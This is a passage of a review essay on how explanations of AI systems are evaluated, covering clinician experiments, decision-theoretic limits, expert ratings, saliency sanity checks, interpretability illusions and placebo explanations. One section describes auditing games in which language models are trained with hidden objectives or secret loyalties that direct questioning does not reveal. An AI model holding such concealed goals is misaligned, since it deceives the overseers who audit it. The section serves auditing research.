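This is plausible, but only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments varied the feedback itself. A positive figure for that group also doesn't mean that the explanations helped. In the Bansal experiment, participants given feedback and explanations beat the AI, but they did just as well with feedback and a confidence score. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder, which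 is a problem for hospitals, where a doctor may not find out whether a diagnosis was right until weeks later, if ever.

### Explanations in front of clinicians

Clinicians have knowledge that online participants lack, so they might be better at noticing when an explanation looks wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with models they had deliberately biased, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*.

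The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

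A summary of *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4% over their baseline when they were given a standard model's predictions with explanations. This figure combines the effects of the predictions and the explanations, so it can't show that the explanations helped. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3%, and explanations did not reverse the decline.

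The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which has nothing to do with why someone can't breathe. The explanations highlighted this, but the clinicians still did not recover from the model's bad advice. As with the chest drain, such an explanation can protect patients only if the doctor recognises the reason as bad and then sets the advice aside, and these clinicians had nine cases in which to learn to do that.

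A more recent experiment looks much more favourable. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with at least one scan and a short description. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group worked alone, and three groups saw different kinds of output from GPT-4, by now an old model:

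| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

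Radiologists who saw the reasoning also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists notice and correct GPT-4's errors.

Differences in the quality of the advice could also explain the result, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations. One extra correct diagnosis in 20 cases could account for up to five percentage points if every radiologist accepted it and would otherwise have been wrong. When the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did best. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every group, the advantage was no longer significant. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison leaves out the cases where the AI's help made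 the most difference, which is true, but those are also the cases where the groups received different advice.

The radiologists' responses to wrong advice don't clearly support the idea that explanations help people catch errors either. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (30.6%). Those who saw a list of five diagnoses repeated GPT-4's first suggestion 80% of the time, even though the list imitates the way doctors are trained to consider alternatives and might be expected to make them more cautious.

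A cleaner design would measure the effect of the explanation by fixing the diagnosis for each case and varying only the accompanying text. The current experiment is better evidence about which kind of output a hospital should ask for, since in practice the diagnosis and the reasoning arrive together.

### How much could an explanation have helped?

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because it is a poor explanation or because no explanation could have helped with the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman) proposes a way to distinguish these cases by calculating how much an explanation could have improved the decisions.

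They first write the task as a decision problem, which requires a list of possible states of the world, a list of actions, a score $u(a, s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and data on how often each state occurs. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the action with the highest expected score.

Without any information about the individual case, this decision-maker has to treat every case alike. The best achievable score is

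$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s)]$$

With the case information $x$, such as the patient's scan and history, the decision-maker can choose a different action for each case:

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a, s) \mid x]\right]$$

The difference, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the value of the case information.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, because the invasive procedure was then unnecessary. Not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. If 40% of patients have the disease, ordering a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 on average and ordering none scores 0.5. The baseline is the higher of the two, 0.5.

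Now suppose the case information splits the patients into two equal groups, one with a 70% risk and one with a 10% risk. The best policy is a biopsy for the first group, which scores 0.7, and none for the second, which scores 0.5:

$$R_X = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.6$$

The case information is worth 0.1, so someone who already scores 0.5 can't gain more than that from it, however good the explanation. If the groups had risks of 45% and 35% instead, the information would still be accurate but worth nothing, because both risks are below 50% and the best choice would be no biopsy for anyone.

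The explanation doesn't appear in these formulas. A heatmap is calculated from the scan and the model's output, so an ideal decision-maker who has both learns nothing new from it. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, says this may be why some people argue that such explanations can't be useful. But real people can miss information in the scan and the model's output, and an explanation may help them extract it. The value of the case information limits how much they can gain this way.

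People also know something before they see any explanation, so the researchers calculate a second limit. They collect people's unaided decisions, give those to the ideal decision-maker in place of the case information, and see what score results. Suppose doctors order a biopsy for 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group, and within each group their choices are unrelated to who has the disease. The patients they pick then have a 58% risk and the rest have a 22% risk. Following their choices scores

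$$R_{\text{human}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.58) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5) = 0.54$$

That leaves 0.06 for an explanation to add. The last step is an ordinary experiment to measure the explanation's *behavioural value*, which is people's average score with it minus their average score without it. If the doctors' score rose from 0.54 to 0.57, the gain of 0.03 would be small in absolute terms but half of what was possible.

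Hullman recommends calculating both limits first and running the experiment only if both are high enough to make it worthwhile. The first calculation needs only data about the task, and the second needs decisions people made without seeing explanations.

The upper limit on performance is harder to calculate for images and text. Because every X-ray is different, an ideal decision-maker who had seen the answers could score perfectly by memorising them. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases into clusters and checking that the resulting policy works on unseen cases. The limit then depends on the clusters, and a person who reads the original text could in principle exceed it by noticing details lost in the clustering.

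### Two old experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to the hotel reviews from Lai and Tan and to the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues. They estimated how much each type of explanation changed people's accuracy, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
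| | Similar reviews as examples | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −0.02 to 0.00 |

On the hotel reviews, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the value of the information in the text, so they had a lot to gain. On the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer that people's own judgements didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say that their method, applied in advance, would have predicted the disappointing results.

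The random heatmap was a placebo explanation, but it still improved accuracy by 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real heatmap, and the intervals for the two overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or made the AI seem more credible, which would have helped on a task where the AI was far more accurate than they were. Guo and colleagues count all three displays as explanations that reliably improved decisions, which is correct as a statement about accuracy. But a team that had compared the real heatmap only with no heatmap would have credited the whole 0.10 to the choice of which words to highlight, when that choice may account for 0.03 or less.

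The account of the sentiment tasks is open to doubt. Guo and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that an explanation can be valuable even if it reveals little about the answer by itself, because it may help people use the rest of the case information. Fok and Weld disagree, holding that explanations aid decisions only when they let people verify the AI's advice. A general warning that a model is unreliable on X-rays with drains would not verify any single diagnosis, but it could help a radiologist decide when to rely on her own judgement. Similarly, the beer-review highlights might have been able to help even though they added no new information. The prediction also came after the results and covered only two experiments. The account would be more convincing if researchers used the method to pick several tasks in advance, some with a high limit and some with a low one, and then found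 gains mainly where the limit was high.

The method also needs someone to define the score. If people disagree only about how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary biopsy, researchers can repeat the calculation with many different weightings and report the worst case. The problem is harder when the score leaves something out, which is when Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations are most needed. A reader of Hullman's post gave the example of a loan officer who learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan for that reason, but a score based on repayment would count the decision as a mistake. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should include the value of explanations in cases like this.

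## What can expert judgement establish?

In the diagnosis experiments, clinicians were the users, and researchers measured what they did with an explanation. It is quicker to ask experts what they think of an explanation, or what it should have highlighted. In *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that the most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% had done in a recent project.

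### Rating, marking and using

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* used radiologists in three ways. Three of them rated the heatmaps for 912 CT images on whether the highlighted regions matched the tumour, whether they missed anything worrying, and whether they included anything irrelevant. Radiologists also marked the tumours so that a program could measure how well the heatmaps overlapped with them. When the three radiologists used the heatmaps to read the scans, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

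The ratings show whether the heatmaps look right to a specialist, the overlap shows whether they highlight the disease, and the reading test is meant to show whether they help radiologists read scans. The reading test is weak evidence because each radiologist read the scans first without heatmaps and then again with them, and people are usually faster and more accurate the second time. If half the scans had come with heatmaps first, the researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of rereading.

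### How to collect ratings

In a careful rating study, researchers choose cases at random, including some that the model got wrong. They don't tell the raters which method produced which explanation (blinding), and they mix in placebo explanations. A rubric describes what each score means, and at least two raters score every item separately before discussing it.

The choice of cases can determine the result of an expert evaluation. Clinicians gave 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. But the model had classified all 100 films correctly, so the score doesn't cover misclassified films, where a doctor most needs a warning. The clinicians also judged that 93% of the heatmaps focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. That standard is easy to meet on a chest X-ray, and without placebo heatmaps it is hard to know how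 a meaningless blob in the middle of the film would have scored.

The experiment by Baer and colleagues is a good example of using a rubric and independent raters, although the raters judged participants' answers and not explanations. The 200 participants described the pattern they thought the simulated AI used to classify curves. Two coders labelled a description "correct" if it named the local peaks or troughs that determined the class, "incorrect" if it named something else, such as the overall trend, and "none" if the participant reported no pattern or only said that the AI looked at the highlighted areas. The coders worked separately, agreed on 173 of the 200 answers, and settled the other 27 by discussion.

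### Cohen's kappa

Agreement on 173 of 200 answers is 86.5%, but two coders who assigned labels at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To find $p_e$, we multiply the two raters' rates of using each label and add up the results:

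$$p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Baer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.745. Rearranging the first formula gives the chance agreement that this implies:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.865 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.47$$

The coders would have agreed on about 47% of the answers by chance, mostly because both would often have chosen "incorrect". After discussion, they labelled 37 answers "correct" (18.5%), 126 "incorrect" (63%) and 37 "none" (18.5%). Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on $0.185^2 + 0.63^2 + 0.185^2$, or about 47%, of the answers. The coders' actual agreement was 39.5 percentage points above chance, about three-quarters of the maximum possible gain of 53 points.

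The same coders recorded whether each answer described only the heatmap and not the curve underneath. They agreed on 97% of the answers, but kappa was 0.841, which implies chance agreement of about 81%. Chance agreement is high when a label is rare. If each coder applied the label to a tenth of the answers at random, they would agree 82% of the time, nearly always because neither had applied it.

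The basic version of kappa treats every disagreement alike, so a 4 against a 5 counts as much as a 1 against a 5. Weighted versions correct this for rating scales. Like Cronbach's alpha, kappa measures only consistency, so two radiologists who share a mistaken idea of what the model uses can still get a high score.

### Comparing heatmaps with experts' outlines

If experts mark the disease first, a program can score any number of heatmaps against their outlines without asking the experts again. That is attractive because specialists' time is expensive. The usual score is intersection over union:

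$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both the outline and the highlighted region}}{\text{area inside either}}$$

If the outline and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 84 of them, the score is 84/116, or 0.72. The average score in the lung cancer project was also 0.72. The pointing game is a more lenient measure that requires only that the heatmap's brightest point fall inside the outline. The project scored 0.91 on this measure.

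Even experts draw different outlines, so a perfect score is an unrealistic target. A 2022 study led by Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren and Pranav Rajpurkar therefore compared heatmaps with human performance. According to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, the study tested seven widely used heatmap methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven consistently did worse than radiologists at locating the disease. The researchers concluded that such heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

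An overlap score also needs a lower baseline. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes a test on collapsed lungs in which most heatmap methods did not beat a program that highlighted the same place on every film, the average location of the disease in the reference outlines. A heatmap method could therefore get a moderate score just because collapsed lungs tend to appear in similar places.

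These results count against using heatmaps to show doctors where the disease is. But as in the study by Cohen and colleagues, a low overlap can't show whether the heatmap or the model is at fault.

### What medical studies ask of experts

Much of the medical literature still relies on experts' opinions. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 papers published between 2017 and 2024. In 178 of them, the researchers reported no validation of the explanations. Of the remaining 193 papers, 104 relied mainly on experts or users for validation, and 74 combined methods, usually including expert feedback. The experts typically judged whether an explanation agreed with how specialists reason about a diagnosis.

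Only ten papers relied on computed measures, and most of those measured the quality of the model's predictions, not its explanations. The share of papers with any validation ranged by scan type from about 43% for MRI to 77% for mammography. Fotopoulos and colleagues say that researchers generally collected expert opinions without more rigorously testing whether the explanations were faithful.

Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, examined in detail 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. The professionals made decisions about patients' cases in 18 studies, and in the other 24 they gave opinions or did some other task as a stand-in for such decisions. Most studies had ten participants or fewer, 29 included no statistical test, and none was preregistered.

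Half of the 42 studies reported a positive effect, 14 reported a mixed one, and only one reported an effect that was not positive. These results look too good, especially compared with the decision experiments, where explanations often made no difference. One reason may be that 16 of the studies assessed an explanation method without comparing it with anything. A doctor asked whether a new heatmap is useful can easily say yes when she has no alternative in front of her.

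### The plausibility objection

Better sampling and statistics would make these ratings more precise, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that even careful ratings are not evidence of faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, meaning that it matches their own reasoning, but not whether it matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation.

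By the same argument, experts' outlines also can't be used to test whether an explanation is faithful. An explanation method has to work when the model is wrong, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should often differ from what the expert would mark. A team that chose its heatmap method by overlap with experts' outlines or by radiologists' ratings would therefore tend to reject the methods that exposed the model's reliance on chest drains.

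Jacovi and Goldberg extend the objection to experiments in which people use explanations to do a job. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon notice that highlighted words signal a correct answer, so they make better decisions. The explanations are useful, yet none of them accurately describes what the model used. An experiment that measures people's decisions can therefore show that an explanation helps them, but not that it is true.

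I think the objection is right about ratings, but the premise that nobody can know what the model uses is too strong. Someone who built a flaw into the model knows at least one thing it uses, which makes a different kind of test possible.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

There is good evidence that a heatmap can look convincing but contain little information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that describes the trained network should change a great deal.

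Guided backpropagation failed in this study too, as did a related method, guided Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomised, while those from simple gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed. Two other methods, which multiply the gradient by the input image, gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the pattern of positive and negative scores in these methods' heatmaps of a bird photograph no longer resembled the original. The bird was still recognisable, though, because multiplying by the image keeps its shape visible whatever the network does.

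In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. The network did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer, much as it would for a network that could recognise digits. The researchers compare such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

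The experiment did not include expert ratings of the heatmaps, so it doesn't measure how many people would be fooled. A chest drain, for example, has sharp edges, so a method of this kind might highlight it for any network, trained or not. A radiologist who saw the drain highlighted could then conclude, without good reason, that the model relied on it.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. A heatmap can change when the weights change and still give a wrong account of them.

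### Can experts recognise a flaw?

Despite this objection, experts can use heatmaps to judge the *model* if other tests have shown that the heatmap method is reasonably faithful, as one of the radiologists in the study by Cohen and colleagues did with the chest tubes.

Researchers can test this by planting a flaw. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did so with models that estimated age from hand X-rays, graded knee arthritis or recognised dog breeds. In one version, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

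They then checked that the model had learned the flaw. They added the tag to untagged images that the model had not put in the tagged class, and counted how often it switched to that class. They considered a model flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and every planted signal.

Heatmaps could reveal the tag when it was in the image, but they also tended to highlight it when the model was sound. The researchers compared the sound models' heatmaps with a picture in which only the tag was highlighted, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the method and the task, so an expert who trusted the heatmaps would have wrongly judged a sound model to be faulty.

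The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some had been told about possible irrelevant signals. The table shows the median answers.

| What people saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, not told | Flawed model, told |
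|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told what to look for and who saw the importance of named concepts rejected the flawed model. This makes sense because that method tests only listed concepts, and the list has to include the tag. Heatmaps lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the sound model's, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the result would not have helped a team much in deciding whether to release the model.

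The participants were not specialists, and a radiologist might be quicker to see that a hospital tag has nothing to do with age. Expertise helps less when the signal a model relies on isn't visible. All the methods had difficulty with the blurred background, and real models can rely on signals that are just as invisible. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which doesn't correspond to any particular part of the image.

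*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of whether explanations can reveal flaws that nobody knows about in advance. It compares explanations from flawed and sound models to measure whether a method could reveal the difference, and argues that some methods may be able to. That would show that the explanations contain evidence of the flaw, but finding out whether an expert would notice it requires an experiment with experts.

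Such an experiment could be quite simple for the X-ray model. The hospital's engineers could train ten pairs of models, with one model in each pair relying on chest drains, and give a radiologist heatmaps from both. She would pick the flawed model in each pair and would not need to rate the heatmaps. Someone who guessed would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time.

### Labelling features inside language models

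Researchers who study the inside of language models are in a similar position to the radiologist, but they have no textbook that explains what a feature should mean. A neuron produces a number for each piece of text. To find out what it responds to, researchers collect the sentences that produce the highest numbers, read them and look for something in common. Language models can now do much of this reading, but for years people did it.

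Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the method can badly mislead researchers. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, one neuron responded most strongly to sentences like "What is the meaning behind the song...", so it seemed to detect questions about songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most strongly to descriptions of historical events that began with a date, and in novels, to people taking something from a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had used only one collection would have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron detects.

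To see how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the neurons), or sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

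| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The last row shows that the annotators found real patterns in the top sentences and were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But arbitrary mixtures of neurons produced patterns as often as single neurons did, and each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar internal numbers, so the top ten sentences for almost any direction are likely to be near neighbours that resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of the language, so a different collection supplies different neighbours.

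This failure is more worrying than one in a careless rating study, because this study had partial blinding, a control and two annotators who mostly agreed. It would still have given the wrong meaning for many neurons if the researchers had stopped at one collection. Raw agreement is also misleading here. The annotators agreed on 27 of the 33 random directions, but they said "yes" to almost all of them, so kappa is zero or slightly below.

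The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several collections of text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by using a large mixed collection and checking that each neuron's top examples come from at least two parts of the collection. It also studies only neurons that promote a particular next word, which are likely to behave more consistently. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

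### Marking experts by what they find

Planted flaws can also avoid this problem for language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and had research teams search for it. Karvonen and colleagues call such tests with planted behaviours "auditing games".

In this exercise, the teams of experts have to say what the model's objective is, rather than judge whether a feature's label seems right or an explanation is satisfying. The people who planted the objective can then check the answer. A neat but false story about a feature, like the one about songs, doesn't count as a success unless it leads to the objective. The exercise also avoids the circular reasoning that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, because the correct answer comes from the model's training and not from the experts' sense of what is reasonable.

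A correct answer doesn't show which tool led to it, because a team may find the planted objective by talking to the model or reading its training data, and learn little from the model's internal features. To measure what the features add, some teams need to work without them. It would also help to include models with nothing planted, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2022, since people who expect to find something may report it in any model.

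Comparing sets of investigative tools takes many attempts, and researchers have started to use AI investigators for this. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 types of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI investigator tries to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools, and its success rate with each set shows how useful that set is.

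Tools that looked good in isolation often failed to help the investigator. Tools that examine a model's internal activity were sometimes useful, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts. A human expert might use the internal tools better than this investigator. The result is still a reason not to judge a tool by how informative its output looks, as raters do.

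The main doubt is whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. *AuditBench* found that behaviours learned from synthetic documents were easier to uncover than those learned from demonstrations, so the difficulty depends partly on how researchers plant them. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point about narrow training. Internal tools gave no benefit in their own test on natural behaviours, which suggests that the doubt is justified. Researchers do not know natural flaws in advance, so they have to check an expert's finding by experiment. If an expert says that the model relies on chest drains, they can edit the drains out of the X-rays and see whether the scores fall.

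## What makes the results of user studies unreliable?

People may trust an AI system more when it gives a reason, whatever the reason is. If a hospital compares a written explanation only with no explanation, it can't tell whether the content helped or whether any text would have worked as well. Realistic tasks, expert participants and larger samples don't solve this problem.

### Placebo explanations

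In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let them go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when it was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing to the request.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Its 30 participants, in three groups of ten, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch to all of them. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations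 that mentioned calories and nutritional values and stated how certain the system was.

When asked whether they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, the three groups gave median answers of 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale. Nobody in the first group chose the salad, but four people in each of the other two groups did.

Eiband and colleagues conclude that placebo explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones, but ten people per group are too few to establish that. If the placebo had no effect on people's choices, all four people who chose salad in the first two groups would still end up in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebo text also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. The four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result.

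A larger experiment in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a different kind of placebo. Participants in every condition saw the input features, a feature attribution and some performance figures, and judged how large a model's error was. One condition added a text that a language model had written about the case being judged, and the placebo condition added a text about a different case.

| Condition | Answers | Correct | Average confidence |
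|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 120 | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Text about this case | 240 | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Text about a different case | 240 | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in total, of which 0.8 came from having any text and 2.1 from having the real text rather than the placebo. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Confidence rose significantly with the real text (p = 0.002), and its rise with the placebo narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). A team that measured only confidence and used no placebo would have reported that the text worked.

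Researchers disagree about what makes a fair placebo explanation. Shymanski and colleagues used statements that repeated what participants already knew, and they consider random or misleading explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. An explanation of the wrong case can mislead participants, and that may be the only reason the real explanation looks good by comparison. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people who saw weak explanations underestimated how accurate an image classifier was.

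In the hotel-review experiment, however, a random heatmap improved people's accuracy. Whether a placebo will raise or lower accuracy is hard to predict, so a study also needs a group that sees no explanation.

Belief in the AI can also have a placebo effect. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people did better and responded faster when they thought an AI was helping them, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. Part of the difference between people working alone and people working with an AI could therefore come from expectations. Comparing two groups that both have the AI, one with explanations and one without, avoids most of this problem, unless the explanations make the AI seem more capable.

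Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked basics such as a baseline or a placebo. They add that the studies rarely involved realistic users or applications and often did not discuss their limitations. They want the AI research community to give more credit for good user studies and to demand higher standards.

### Conclusions that go beyond the participants

A sound experiment on American students may reveal little about Japanese radiologists. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, checked how researchers worded their conclusions in 220 papers with user studies, published between 2012 and July 2022. In 150 of them (68.2%), at least one conclusion was about people or users in general. One paper used a pilot study to draw such a conclusion about what users want to know when an AI makes an error.

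Peters and Carman found that only 26 of the 220 papers they reviewed gave any reason for their sample size. They would have accepted even a limited budget or the sample size of an earlier study as a reason.

The 68.2% includes every paper with at least one broad sentence, even if the rest of the paper was careful. The present tense alone could make a sentence broad, because "users prefer rules" is a claim about users in general, while "users preferred rules" describes an experiment. Some of these papers were probably just carelessly worded.

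In 107 of the 152 papers that tested only lay users, there was no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' experience with computing or AI. A sample of "lay people" recruited online could therefore include many programmers, and earlier studies have found that such experience changes how people respond to explanations.

In a separate review of 206 papers, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2024) found that 99 did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had only participants from Western, industrialised, rich countries, and 63 of these still drew general conclusions. In 193 of the 206 papers, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect their results.

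Culture may affect which explanations people prefer. In psychology experiments, Americans tended to explain a person's behaviour by character or beliefs, while participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China relied more on circumstances and social roles. For example, Americans might say a nurse helped a patient because she is kind, while the other participants might say it was her job. Most of the AI explanations in the 206 papers described something inside the model, such as the features it weighted most. Peters and Carman suspect that many people outside the West would prefer explanations that also mention the model's task or its social context.

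This is still a guess. The psychology experiments were about human behaviour, and people may not expect software to have the same kinds of reasons. None of the 206 papers examined whether people from different cultures respond differently to the two kinds of explanation.

Reviews of user studies can make broad conclusions look better established than they are. Of 34 such reviews, 28 drew conclusions that were not limited to any particular group of people. Miller's survey, for example, says that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event.

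Peters and Carman recommend that researchers justify their sample size, ask participants about relevant experience, and state whom the results apply to. They also suggest reporting results in the past tense, which reminds readers that a result describes one group of people on one occasion, though it adds no evidence.

### Different measures in every study

If one team finds that heatmaps increase trust and another finds that they don't, the heatmaps may differ, or the teams may have measured different things and called both trust. In their review, Kim and colleagues counted 30 different qualities that researchers had measured, and found that only 19 of 73 studies shared an evaluation framework with another study. Even studies that used the same framework applied it in different ways.

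These 73 studies were probably better than average in one respect, because Kim and colleagues excluded any study that tested explanations in a single condition with no comparison. They also excluded explanations of images, such as heatmaps, so their figures may not hold for medical imaging.

Another review, *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), found a lack of validation, standardisation and documentation. It also found that user studies often did not evaluate the explanations themselves. For example, a team might ask people whether they liked the whole system, but their answers would depend on its speed and accuracy as much as on its explanations.

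Using the same questionnaire in every study would make results easier to compare. But any flaw in the questionnaire would then affect every study, so researchers need to validate it first.

### Many outcomes and late exclusions

Having many measures to choose from also makes it easier to find an effect that isn't there. Suppose a team compares four types of explanation with no explanation, and records trust, satisfaction, confidence, accuracy and speed for each. That makes 20 comparisons. If none of the explanations has any effect, each comparison still has a 5% chance of being significant at the usual threshold. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

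$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. In practice the outcomes are usually related, since people who trust a system also tend to be satisfied with it. That normally brings the 64% down, but it can remain far above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the chance of any false positive falls back to about 5%, but the study will also miss more real effects.

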